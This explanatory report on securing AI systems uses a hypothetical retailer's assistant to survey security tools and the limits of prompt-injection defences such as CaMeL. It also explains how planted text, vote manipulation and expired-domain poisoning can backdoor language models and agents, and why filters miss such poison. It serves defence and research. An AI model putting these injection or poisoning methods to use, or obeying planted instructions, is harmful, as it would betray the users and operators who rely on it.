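Several of the companies that make this argument sell AI security products. IBM promotes its security products alongside the article, and Cisco ends its white paper by advertising its AI Defense platform. Malcolm Harkins wrote *Traditional Cybersecurity Controls DO NOT STOP Attacks Against AI* as chief security and trust officer of HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models. His best point is that conventional security protects data while a company stores or sends it, but does not establish whether the data is fit for training. The retailer could encrypt a poisoned dataset and still train on it.

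Cisco also cites its own survey, in which 86% of companies deploying AI reported an AI security incident within the past year. This figure is weak evidence that new tools are needed, because the survey's examples of incidents include data compromise and attacks on AI infrastructure, which conventional security already covers.

Groups with less to sell make similar arguments. OpenSSF is a foundation, although its guide came from a collaboration between Dell and Ericsson. Ericsson has its own AI to protect, and its *MLSecOps protecting the AI/ML lifecycle in telecom* is about the models in telecoms networks. The generative AI project at OWASP (2026) publishes openly licensed research, but its sponsors have included security vendors, and larger firms have since bought several of those vendors.

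Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Canadian universities support this view in *SecMLOps* (2026). They argue that isolated measures and patches after deployment cannot adequately address weaknesses that arise throughout a model's life. They illustrate their framework with a pedestrian-detection system, where a mistake could kill someone, and find that security measures involve trade-offs with performance.

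Hardly any of these authors want to separate AI security completely from existing security. Harkins calls firewalls, encryption and access control essential, and Cisco concedes that AI "is still fundamentally software". OpenSSF describes MLSecOps as a layer on top of existing security, which should already be robust and mature. IBM wants to extend the SOC and says its "AI-SOC" is not a new department. Their disagreement with people like Lai and Spring is narrower than their titles suggest, and is mainly about how much specialist knowledge and how many specialist tools are needed to extend existing security to AI.

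### What each kind of tool inspects

The specialised tools fall into seven classes. Vendors' names for them overlap, so it is more useful to ask what a product takes in, what it checks and what it can decide.

Before training, **data scanners** check a dataset for missing values, impossible entries and violations of the company's own rules. OpenSSF names two open-source examples, Great Expectations and Deequ. Deequ's developers describe its checks as "unit tests for data". The retailer could require every support ticket to match a real order, and could compare each batch with the last. A scanner that tracks the share of records from each source would detect the insider's switch to a 70/30 split. When a check fails, the scanner can reject the batch or stop the training run. These tools mostly test data quality, so a carefully written false ticket may pass.

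**Model scanners** examine a model file before anyone opens it. Some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as the model loads. Scanners such as the open-source ModelScan search for this code and can keep a file that contains it out of the registry. Cisco extends the idea to searching models for backdoors and datasets for poisoned data. That is much harder than finding executable code, so buyers should ask which of the two a product attempts.

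**AI bill-of-materials generators** use information from the build system and the model registry to produce an inventory of the models, datasets, libraries and services in an application. The inventory doesn't detect attacks by itself, but when news breaks of something like the LiteLLM compromise, the retailer can search it instead of asking every team what it installed. The retailer can also refuse to release any application with an incomplete inventory.

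Software inventory formats are still developing. In its 2025 guide, OpenSSF says that CycloneDX, a common format, does not yet cover key parts of machine learning pipelines, but the guide's reference list describes CycloneDX as supporting AI bills of materials. The latest version of SPDX, a rival format, can record AI-related information.

**Posture management** tools connect to a company's cloud accounts, find the AI systems there and check their configuration. Rapid7's *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* defines the practice as discovering, assessing and continuously monitoring the risks of models, training data, pipelines, interfaces and behaviour in use. At the retailer, such a tool might find a forgotten test model open to the internet or a folder of tickets that every employee can read. It then ranks the problems, which staff usually have to fix.

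The label came partly from marketing. *Emerging GenAI Security Solutions* (Torkura, 2024) reproduces an OWASP description of it as a term "promoted by vendors & analysts". OX Security argues that posture management can list assets and flag exposures but does not govern decisions at the prompt. The criticism is fair, though OX Security is promoting a successor category.

**Automated attack testing**, often called automated red teaming, sends a running model many hostile inputs and scores the replies. Garak, an open-source tool from Nvidia, does this for language models, while TextAttack and Foolbox generate inputs meant to fool classifiers. Cisco sent more than 100 attack prompts to a DeepSeek model and reported that every one succeeded. A company can block a release based on such a score.

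If the company tested only the bare model, the retailer can learn little from the score about its own assistant, which has different instructions, retrieved documents and a refund tool. The retailer should test the whole application, with the tool connected to a dummy account, and repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning.

**Runtime filters** inspect messages while the application is in use. They look for signs of prompt injection, personal data or forbidden content, and can pass, edit or block a message. Vendors sell some of them as firewalls and others as guardrails. In the OWASP definitions that Torkura reproduces, a firewall mainly keeps out malicious inputs and unauthorised users, while guardrails mainly keep the model's answers within ethical, legal and functional limits. Both definitions include detecting hostile inputs, so they differ mostly in emphasis. The filter's position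 matters more, because a filter that checks only what the customer types will miss an injected instruction that arrives in a product review.

**AI detection and response** looks for patterns across many events. A filter may find nothing wrong with any single query, but 40,000 similar queries from one account over two weeks could be an attempt at model extraction. IBM suggests collecting signals from several places:

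- In the data, shifts in the mix of labels or sources, and unusual access to the systems that import data.
- In the model, retraining that nobody authorised, altered files and unexplained differences between versions.
- In live use, repetitive queries and unstable confidence scores.

The SOC then needs rules that turn these signals into alerts. IBM proposes basing them on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. For instance, analysts could turn the ATLAS entry for data poisoning into a search for anomalies in the training pipeline. Possible responses include slowing a user's queries, returning to an earlier model and isolating a pipeline.

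The table places each class on the pipeline and shows where the retailer would install it.

| Tool class | Pipeline stage | Where the retailer installs it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scanner | Data collection and every retraining | Between the ticket export and the fine-tuning job | Reject a batch or stop training |
| Model scanner | Experimentation and deployment | At the entrance to the model registry, for downloaded and finished models | Refuse a file |
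| AI bill-of-materials generator | Building and packaging | In the automated build, once for each version | Nothing alone, though a release rule can require a complete list |
| Posture management | All stages | Outside the pipeline, with read access to the cloud accounts | Report and rank weaknesses |
| Automated attack testing | Testing before each release | Against a copy of the assistant with a dummy refund account | Fail a version |
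| Runtime filter | Serving and application | Around each call to the model, including retrieved text and proposed refunds | Pass, edit or block a message |
| AI detection and response | Training, serving and monitoring | In the SOC's SIEM system, with records from the assistant and the training pipeline | Raise an alert, slow a user, restore an old model or isolate a pipeline |

### Duplicated work and divided responsibility

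Critics of a separate AI security discipline can cite its supporters' own material. Cisco pairs its AI tools with familiar ones: model scanning with the scanning of open-source libraries, attack testing with ordinary vulnerability testing, and runtime filters with the firewalls that protect websites. A company that buys a second product for each job has two sets of rules to maintain and two streams of alerts to read.

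Companies are already spending heavily on the new tools. Gartner (2026) forecasts that the market for securing AI will grow from about $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $4.8 billion in 2027. Nearly half of each year's total is in a category called "other", which suggests that analysts have not settled what the products are. The forecast only partly supports specialisation. Gartner expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access control and prompt injection, and access control has long been part of general security work.

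Responsibility may be a bigger problem than cost. Latio's *AI Security Market Report* (2025) groups AI security products by the teams likely to use them. It assigns control over employees' data to IT, posture management to infrastructure teams, and protection of running applications to the people who secure software. It lists the SOC only for products that use AI to help with security work. At the retailer, a filter might warn the application team about a suspicious product review while the SOC investigates a run of strange refunds, and neither team would see the whole incident.

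Supporters reply that a familiar name does not mean the old tool can do the job. OpenSSF gives the example of a code scanner, which may catch a dangerous command in a training script but will not warn that the script for evaluating the model is inadequate. The example supports adding new checks but not necessarily new products, since a company could add the checks to its existing tools. The OWASP SAMM team, which maintains a model for assessing how well organisations build secure software, takes roughly that approach in *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026). It treats AI applications as software with specialised security challenges.

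Supporters propose different ways to assign responsibility. Zhang and colleagues define eight roles, including a "SecMLOps engineer" who handles operational security, incident response and security testing. This role fills the gap in OpenSSF's table of roles, but one engineer cannot be on duty around the clock. IBM would send AI alerts through the SOC's normal triage and have data scientists take part in the response. IBM says this makes ownership shared and accountability explicit, but it does not specify who may withdraw a model outside working hours.

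IBM's arrangement addresses most of the complaint about duplication, because there is one queue of alerts and one team on duty. The retailer would still have to decide who has authority over which decisions. A SOC analyst can suspend the refund tool without knowing how the model works. Deciding whether somebody poisoned the fraud model requires more expertise, because an odd pattern in the orders may be an attack or a real change in what customers buy. OpenSSF considers subject-matter experts crucial for that kind of judgement, and the SOC needs to know which ones to call.

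## The view that limiting what a model can do matters more than detection

People who hold the third view assume that some planted sentences will get past any filters and tests that specialists install around the retailer's assistant. They ask what an outsider with full control of the assistant could do, and they want the retailer to limit that before spending more on detecting attacks.

### Why prompt injection may never have a complete fix

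The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made the case for this view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post published on 8 December 2025. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, thinks the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads many security professionals.

SQL injection works when a website puts the text a customer types into its order-number box directly into a database command. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately. The database uses that text only to fill the blank, so it treats an attacker's command as an order number and finds no match. David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

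A language model only predicts the next token, or word fragment, from everything in its prompt, so it has no equivalent of the blank. Developers can mark the reviews as data, or train the model to favour the retailer's instructions. Both make an attack less likely to work, but the model still processes all the text the same way. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

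This prediction has some experimental support but has not been proven. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by other researchers, who found that current models do not keep instructions and data usably separate and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably fixes this. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents, and describe their own results as preliminary.

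### The confused deputy

David C would rather treat prompt injection as a case of the *confused deputy*, an old problem in which a person tricks a program into using authority that the person lacks. For example, a reporting program might have permission to write to every folder on a company's server. A junior employee who cannot edit the payroll file asks the program to save a report under that file's name, and the program overwrites the payroll file. Programmers can fix this by making the program check the employee's permissions before saving.

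That fix works because the program can identify who made the request. The assistant's prompt, however, may contain text from the retailer, the customer and a dozen reviewers, and the model cannot reliably identify whose instructions it is following. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

David C tells designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. The retailer would never give a stranger a login to its payment system, so it should limit the payments that an assistant reading strangers' text can make. He recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies the same rules whatever the model has read. He also advises companies to log enough to notice suspicious activity and to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining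 risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

### Dropping the model's privileges

One rule is that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C takes this rule from a discussion on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a security model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. Under Biba's rules, a program that reads untrustworthy data becomes untrustworthy itself and is no longer allowed to change anything that requires more trust.

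Suppose a customer complains to the retailer about a broken lamp. As long as the assistant has read only her message, it has the same privileges she does. It can request a return of her order, as she could on the website, but it can't approve her refund because she can't either. A separate program decides on the refund after checking the price, the date and whether the retailer has already paid it.

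Next, the assistant fetches the lamp's reviews to see whether other buyers had the same problem. The reviews were written by strangers, who have no right to act on her order, so the software around the model disables the returns tool while the reviews are in the prompt. If a review contains a planted instruction to file a return, the model may try to follow it, but the call to the tool will fail.

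The retailer can recover some of the lost convenience by having the assistant file the return before it reads the reviews, or by having a second model with no tools read the reviews and report only "yes" or "no". Many useful jobs are harder to rearrange. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who wrote the rule admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

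### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to keep more of those capabilities. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. Suppose one of the retailer's staff types, "Refund order 4471 by the amount the customer asks for in her complaint."

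1. The planning model receives this request and a description of the tools, but not the complaint. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which opens the complaint, extracts the amount, looks up the order and pays that amount to the card on the order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the complaint, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a value of the requested kind, in this case a number.
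4. The interpreter stores the number with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the number.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their origins, and then allows or denies the call.

If the complaint contains a hidden instruction to send $900 to another account, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return a number. The program has no line that pays another account, and nothing in the complaint can add one. Security researchers call this protection against outsiders adding steps *control-flow integrity*.

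The attacker can still turn a $40 refund into a $900 one. Only the policy can prevent that, for instance by rejecting any amount higher than the price in the order record. CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trusted. That is reasonable for the retailer's staff, but an assistant that takes requests from the public would need separate limits on what each customer may ask for.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 security cases set in simulated workplace, banking, travel and messaging applications. Each security test gives an agent an ordinary task, hides an attacker's instruction in the data it will read, and checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL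 is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so each task would cost nearly three times as much at the same prices.

Debenedetti and colleagues showed that CaMeL can still leak private information indirectly, for example through an error that an attacker triggers. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed in advance, so the security result doesn't show how CaMeL would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

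### Six patterns for safer agents

Several of CaMeL's developers also helped write a more general guide, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In it, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, so they ask what useful work a restricted agent could do. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

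| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Steer the choice towards another action on the list, if the attacker can write the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
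| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and returns values that the first cannot see | Change those values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Change values that the program handles, unless a policy blocks the result |
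| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not how the model presents the results |

One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They think the documents it retrieves pose little risk if product reviews are excluded, because the retailer's own employees wrote the rest. The complaints assistant does retrieve reviews, and leaving them out may be the easiest way to protect it.

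For the furniture chatbot, the paper treats the customer's own prompt as the greater concern. It suggests limiting the chatbot to a fixed list of permitted requests and removing the prompt before the model writes up the results. To prevent one customer from returning another's order, the retailer can ask the customer to log in when the chatbot starts a return, as ordinary websites already do.

### Products and follow-up research

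Google has put some of these ideas into its Chrome browser, which can now carry out tasks on websites for its user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", inspired partly by CaMeL. The main model reads web pages and proposes each action. The critic, a second model, receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. Google Cloud lists the critic as one of the protections in Chrome's auto browse feature.

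The critic provides a weaker guarantee than CaMeL's interpreter because it is a model and can misjudge an action. Chrome adds fixed rules that deny the agent direct access to stored passwords and require it to ask the user before opening any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Google also limits which websites the agent may use during a task, although it started with a simpler version of this control than it had designed. Parker does not report how often these protections stop attacks. Chrome also runs a prompt injection detector.

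*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. The researchers built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in its database. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The first two agents treated the planted instruction as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which trusts its user's requests. That agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address as well.

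Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. Even a 0.2% success rate can still matter, because it is an average on a benchmark and an attacker needs only one route that works.

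Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose planner writes a program with many branches for what the screen might show. This agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add new steps, but misleading content on the screen could still influence which branch the agent took.

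*SPA* (2026) deals with agents that keep data between requests, where a planted instruction might take effect days later. It attaches a record of each value's origin to the stored data, so the restrictions also apply to later requests.

### Lost usefulness

Critics think that figures like 77% understate how much such limits reduce an agent's usefulness. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper written mostly by researchers at Nvidia, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or permissions partway through, though real work often requires this. In one of their examples, an agent plans to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has moved to a new address. An agent that cannot revise its plan will keep calling the old address. A coding assistant also needs to revise its plan,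 because it cannot determine which files to change until it has read the error message.

Even on AgentDojo, the losses can be larger. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that deterministic defences have reduced task completion by up to 30%. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced a related design called FIDES, describes that design's loss as modest. FIDES lets the planning model look at untrusted data if necessary but then restricts what the model may do, much as the privilege-drop rule would.

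Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, reply that benchmarks unfairly compare a secured agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that effectively gets unlimited approvals. In practice, companies require a person to approve each important action an undefended agent takes, and benchmarks don't count that work. An agent that tracks where its data came from needs approval only for actions it cannot show to be safe. In their tests, basic tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

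This is a good reply for companies that already require approvals. It helps less with jobs such as debugging, where almost every step depends on something the agent has just read. For these jobs, Xiang and colleagues propose letting agents revise their plans, with a second model judging each revision from a structured summary instead of the raw text. They accept that this gives up any formal guarantee, and aim to make easy attacks fail and the rest harder to carry out.

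The loss may be small for the retailer. Its assistant does a few predictable jobs, so its developers can write most of the plans in advance.

### Policies that people must write

CaMeL's interpreter enforces whatever policy it receives, including a bad one. Xiang and colleagues criticise CaMeL's policy for bank transfers on AgentDojo, which requires the user to supply the recipient. If a user asks the agent to pay an emailed bill, the policy blocks a legitimate payment because the account number comes from the bill. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers, the agent may look up the price online, where a planted instruction could raise the amount. The policy doesn't check the amount, so the payment goes through. A refund policy that checked only the customer's card would also let an inflated amount through.

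Somebody must also decide which data to trust. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the least developed part of all the systems they reviewed. Most of those systems trust the user's input, but an employee might paste in text from a malicious website.

When a policy cannot settle a case, the system usually asks a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Kolluri and colleagues would reduce the number of questions. If an email contains ten tasks, their agent can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but a user who misses an instruction hidden in the email approves it along with the rest.

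Better tools can catch some mistakes. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a policy that allows a payment the user requested but rejects a recipient who appears only in a document the agent has read. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's program before it runs, against rules that cover the whole task. In one of their examples, a SOC agent must get approval from the incident response team before it disconnects a computer from the network. The software rejects a plan that lacks this step and reports the omission to the planning model, but a person still has to recognize that the rule is needed.

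The retailer has an advantage here because its returns policy already sets time limits and maximum amounts. Its developers can turn much of the policy into code. A company that wants one agent to handle any office task has no such document to start from.

### How far the security results go

Narisetty and colleagues complain that researchers have tested these designs mainly against fixed lists of attacks, the same method that once made many detection products look strong. They ran a small test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they then wrote specifically to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it. The test used one small model and one hand-written attack, and the researchers say the 2.6% figure may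 partly reflect a weak attack.

These defences also do not address some harms, by design. CaMeL controls actions and does not try to prevent misleading text. If a planted review makes the assistant tell a customer that she has no right to a refund, the assistant makes no tool call, so the interpreter has nothing to block. Supporters can reply that a wrong answer usually does less damage than a wrong payment, but that depends on the business, and the argument is weak for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

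These assumptions also exclude poisoned weights. Kolluri and colleagues treat the planning model as trusted, and Narisetty and colleagues assume the attacker does not control the weights. A planning model with a backdoor could write a harmful program in response to an honest request, without any planted text.

Limits outside the model would still help in that case. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt, and a cap on refunds applies no matter why the assistant requests a refund. This approach helps less with the retailer's fraud model, because that model uses no tools and its output is the decision to accept or reject an order. The retailer could have staff review large orders, but if somebody has trained the model to treat certain parcel lockers as safe, small fraudulent orders to those lockers would still go through.

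## Can poisoned training data be found before training?

One way to protect the retailer's fraud model is to keep the criminals' orders out of its training data. How hard that is depends first on who can write to the data.

### Who can write to each source

Most of the text used to train large language models comes from web crawls, in which software visits web pages in bulk and saves their contents. Anyone who runs a website or comments on one can add text to a crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments in saved copies of the pages with their own text, then ran the copies through the processing steps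 of Dolma 3, an open training set. The planted text survived extraction from the page 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the training set.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the finished dataset must try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have comments, and software can post that many. Graf and colleagues caution that some sites may block automated posts in ways a saved page doesn't show.

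A company that buys a dataset, or pays contractors to write examples, lets the supplier's staff add to or change its training data. Employees and intruders with stolen logins can alter internal records. Many of those records, such as the retailer's support tickets, also contain text from outsiders.

Anyone with an account can give feedback on a model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user can change a model for everybody with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The attack works because a model gives varying answers to the same prompt. The user writes a prompt that sometimes produces the false answer he wants, upvotes that answer when it appears and downvotes the others. When the developers train on these votes, the false answer becomes more likely for other users too. Hillel and colleagues used this method to plant invented facts,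 insecure programming habits and fake financial news.

Developers often use such votes to train a reward model, a second model that scores the main model's answers during training. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned preference data made a reward model strongly favour the attacker's answers over the ones people had originally preferred.

### Data that changes after review

Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. The publisher reviews the content at each address and distributes the list, and users download the content themselves, perhaps years later. Some of the domain names will have expired by then, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out. Anyone who buys an expired name controls what later users download from it, so those users may train on something the publisher never saw. This is called split-view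 poisoning. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, says that roughly $1,000 often buys enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that $60 is sometimes enough.

The publisher can guard against this problem by listing a content hash beside each address, the same kind of fingerprint that lock files use to check software packages. The user then discards any download that does not match its hash. Files with harmless changes, such as resized images, also fail the check, so users lose some good data.

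A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the publisher recorded the hash. Carlini and colleagues also described *frontrunning*, in which an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before the site saves a scheduled copy of its pages. Editors may correct the page an hour later, but the saved copy keeps the bad edit, and its hash will match. The NSA guidance suggests that sites save their pages in random order or hold edits for review before releasing the copy.

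Web crawls are harder to protect because nobody has reviewed an original version to compare them with. The guidance suggests looking for agreement between sources, such as trusting an image and its caption only when they appear together on many websites. For text, an attacker who can post comments on thousands of sites might be able to fake that agreement. The guidance advises organisations that cannot vet crawled data to avoid it for now.

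### The 250-document experiment

If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises earlier experiments that planted lasting behaviours by poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of the data used in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the next experiment.

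In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share of poisoned data matters. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They normally gave each model about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio, so the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

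The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted a model that would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally the rest of the time. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models in all.

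The measure of the attack's effect was perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, or roughly one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The attack worked about as well on both models, although the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the larger one.

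Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% of the data or 5%. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

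The pretraining result covers only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models with at most 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models have. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

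The comment estimate and the 250-document result also involve texts of very different lengths. Graf and colleagues planted comments that averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues used whole documents of 1,680 tokens, so 250 short comments may not have the same effect. Some developers have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

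### What the 2026 experiments add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, with a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They also included the later training, using clean data to teach each model to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and work as an agent that types commands on a computer.

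The attack survived. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's own request. With this trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of characters hidden in other text worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

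Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as in a technical manual, produced the 92.7% result, while sample conversations that showed an agent obeying the trigger produced only 3.2%. The more effective form is also harder to spot when filtering data.

However, 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare string, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full 0.1% rate. These were single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, and they had only a small effect on the agent's actions. The experiment doesn't test whether the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

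The evidence on whether later training removes the effects of poisoning is mixed. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model chose the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean instruction training, the difference was 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect in this study but more in the agent study. A specific rule tied to a trigger may be harder to erase than a general preference because ordinary training examples seldom contain the trigger, though neither study tested this explanation.

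Clean data does dilute the damage from crude sabotage, by contrast. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much general quality a model loses when part of its training text is corrupted, and found that the loss depended on the poisoned share. They fitted Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants. If a were 1, halving the share would halve the damage. The fitted values changed with model size and training length.

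The NSA guidance recommends adding more clean training data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. This should help against a general loss of quality, but it looks unreliable against a backdoor, since 20 times as much clean text did not protect the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

### What each defence can catch

The NSA guidance recommends all the data checks in this table, along with testing the model whenever new data goes into it.

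| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source control | Text from unknown or untrusted writers | Poison from a trusted supplier, an employee or a real customer |
| Hashing and signing | Changes after somebody hashed or signed the data | Poison that was already there |
| Outlier filtering | Text that looks unusual, such as gibberish | Fluent text on a normal subject |
| Deduplication | Copies and near-copies | The same message in new words, or inside otherwise different pages |
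| Behavioural tests after training | A general loss of quality, and bad behaviour that testers think to look for | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |

Developers can control their data sources more precisely than with a list of approved websites. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments before extracting a page's text, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of a page over time to find recent additions. Developers who do this will also lose some useful discussion.

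Deduplication did not remove the planted comments, because the software compared whole pages and each page was different. Comparing shorter passages would catch an attacker who pastes the same comment on many pages. It would be less effective against Hu and colleagues' documents, which a language model wrote on thousands of topics and in 50 styles.

There is more evidence on outlier filtering than on the other methods, and most of it is discouraging. The ordinary filters that developers use to select good web text are a poor starting point. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested one on Poison Fountain, text that opponents of AI supply to spoil training data. The filter rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. The filter scores writing quality, so it can accept false text that is well written.

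Filters that flag unusual text can catch less poison than random removal would. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of perplexity filtering on three poisoned datasets, with the false-positive rate held under 5%. Discarding 5% of the examples at random would catch about 5% of the poison. The filter caught 2.8% in one dataset and none in the other two, because the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. A filter that flagged unusually predictable text might have caught them, but a defender would need to know in advance to use one.

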